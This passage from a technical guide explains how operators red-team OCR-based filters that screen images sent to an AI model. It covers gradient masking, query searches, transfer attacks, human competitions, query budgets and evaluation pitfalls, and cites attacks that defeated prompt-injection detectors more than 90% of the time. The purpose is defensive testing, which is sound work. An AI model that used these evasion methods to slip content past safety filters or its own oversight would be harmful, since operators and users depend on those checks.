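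Gradient masking can also occur when every step is differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an image-processing network that was placed in front of an existing classifier and, by masking gradients, made it look unusually resistant to attack. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that any filter is robust, whether or not it contains a text-only step.

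Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when they calculate gradients, then check the resulting images on the real system. They also recommend trying attacks that don't use gradients. If one of these succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was probably not working properly.

### Queries, transfer and human testers

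In a query-based test, software submits slightly different versions of an image and uses the filter's responses to choose the next version. Each response may be a score, a transcript or only the decision to pass or block. The operator should test with the information a real user could get, and also with more, in case the extra information leaks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how much such a search can change a result. They tested four detectors that screen typed text for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. Their search received each detector's score and decision. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. These detectors did not have to read images, so the rates do not carry over to OCR-based filters. But an OCR-based filter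 still has a classifier that can fail in this way, as well as an OCR engine that can misread the text.

A transfer test runs the filter on images made to fool a different engine. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a source model as similar to the target as possible, which for a filter could be an earlier version of its own engine. The operator should count any loss of the marker phrase as a failure, not only the intended misreading.

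People are still useful testers. More than 500 took part in Nasr and colleagues' online competition. In a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Because there were many participants, the result does not show that one person would beat the software. An operator could run a smaller competition in which testers who know how the filter works try to make an image containing a marker phrase that the assistant reads and the filter misses.

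In all of these tests, an altered image counts towards the reading gap only if the assistant still reads its text. A search aimed only at corrupting the filter's transcript may also make the text unreadable to the assistant.

### Query budgets and stopping rules

The operator has to set the number of queries before the test, or the testers may stop as soon as the result looks good. That number should reflect what a determined user could do. If a forum allows each account 50 uploads a day, someone with ten accounts could submit 3,500 images in a week.

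The DeepSeek-OCR pilot followed several good rules. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for success in advance, allowed at most 181 calls per page and counted every call, including those that returned nothing. They also planned control runs with random noise, blur and compression. The pilot did not count an empty transcript as a success for the attack, but a test of a filter should.

The pilot's query budget was small. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-free attacks on image classifiers can easily take more than 100,000 queries. Nine pages are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. With no successes in nine attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0% to about 30%.

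Doubling the search budget is a simple way to check whether it was large enough. If a search with 200 calls per image finds failures on 6 of 50 images and one with 400 calls finds them on 11, the first search stopped too early. If a search with 800 calls still finds them on only 11, the operator has some reason to stop, although a different method might find more.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an image as a failure if any method succeeds on it. If, out of 50 images, the search defeats the filter on 11, transfer on 5 and human testers on 8, the failures may cover 17 different images. The failure rate is then 34%, compared with 22% for the best single method.

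Even a large test can't prove that a filter is secure. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences with stronger attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### Mistakes that invalidate the result

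Test results don't apply to the live filter if it runs a different engine, which can happen even when the engine's name is the same. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example because they store its parameters less precisely to save computation. The operator should test through the same provider and with the same settings as the live service.

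A forbidden request that gets past the filter counts as a miss even if the assistant refuses it. Suppose the filter lets 40 forbidden requests through and the assistant refuses 30 of them. Users get 10 forbidden answers, but the filter has missed 40 requests. If the operator switches to an assistant that refuses less often, the number of forbidden answers could rise to 40 without any change in the filter. The operator therefore needs to log the filter's decision, the assistant's answer and any check on that answer separately.

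The operator also has to check that people can read the test images. In the worked example, the 15 images that neither system read count as a shared blind spot only because people could read them. If people could read only 9, the other 6 may be bad images. The readers should not know the phrases in advance. For DecoyBench, İncidelen and colleagues told participants to write only what they read and to leave the answer blank if they could read nothing. Text that the assistant can read but people cannot still belongs in the test, because the assistant may follow it.

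An operator can also spoil its test set by using it to adjust the filter. If engineers look at the 35 misses and tune the filter until it reads them, a second run on the same images will overstate the improvement on new uploads. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final result. The operator should also keep images that share a phrase or template in the same part.

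### Retesting after updates

A better assistant can widen the gap. Suppose the operator updates the assistant in the worked example, and the new version also reads 10 of the 15 images that neither system could read before. The assistant's reading rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the reading gap grows from 35 images to 45, or 22.5% of all the images. The filter has not changed, so testing it alone would not reveal the larger gap.

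The operator should repeat the paired test whenever the filter, the model, image sizes, compression or accepted file types change. Rerunning the old test images shows which results changed, while testing new images shows whether the filter has become too closely fitted to the old ones. A hosted model may change without notice, so it also makes sense to run a small fixed set of images on a regular schedule.

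### Records for another team

The International Network recommends keeping full logs together with the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. A paired reading test needs some further records:

| Record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Original files and correct phrases | To test the same images and score them in the same way |
| The image that reached each reader, or its size and format | To tell a reading error from a difference in resizing |
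| Versions and providers of the OCR engine, classifier and assistant | To test the same system, or identify what has changed |
| Requests to the assistant and model settings | To reproduce its transcripts and answers |
| Every transcript and decision, including empty results, refusals and timeouts | To check that no failures are missing from the totals |
| Answers from the human readers | To verify which images people could read |
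| Scoring rule, query budget and stopping rule, with the date they were set | To confirm that the testers did not choose them after seeing the results |

Some operators will not be able to publish their images, especially if these resemble private uploads, but they can still publish the counts for all four cases, overall and for each style. Another team can recalculate the reading gap and its interval from those counts. Altered images that defeated the filter may also work against other engines, so the operator should send them privately to the engine's developer and publish only how often each stage failed.
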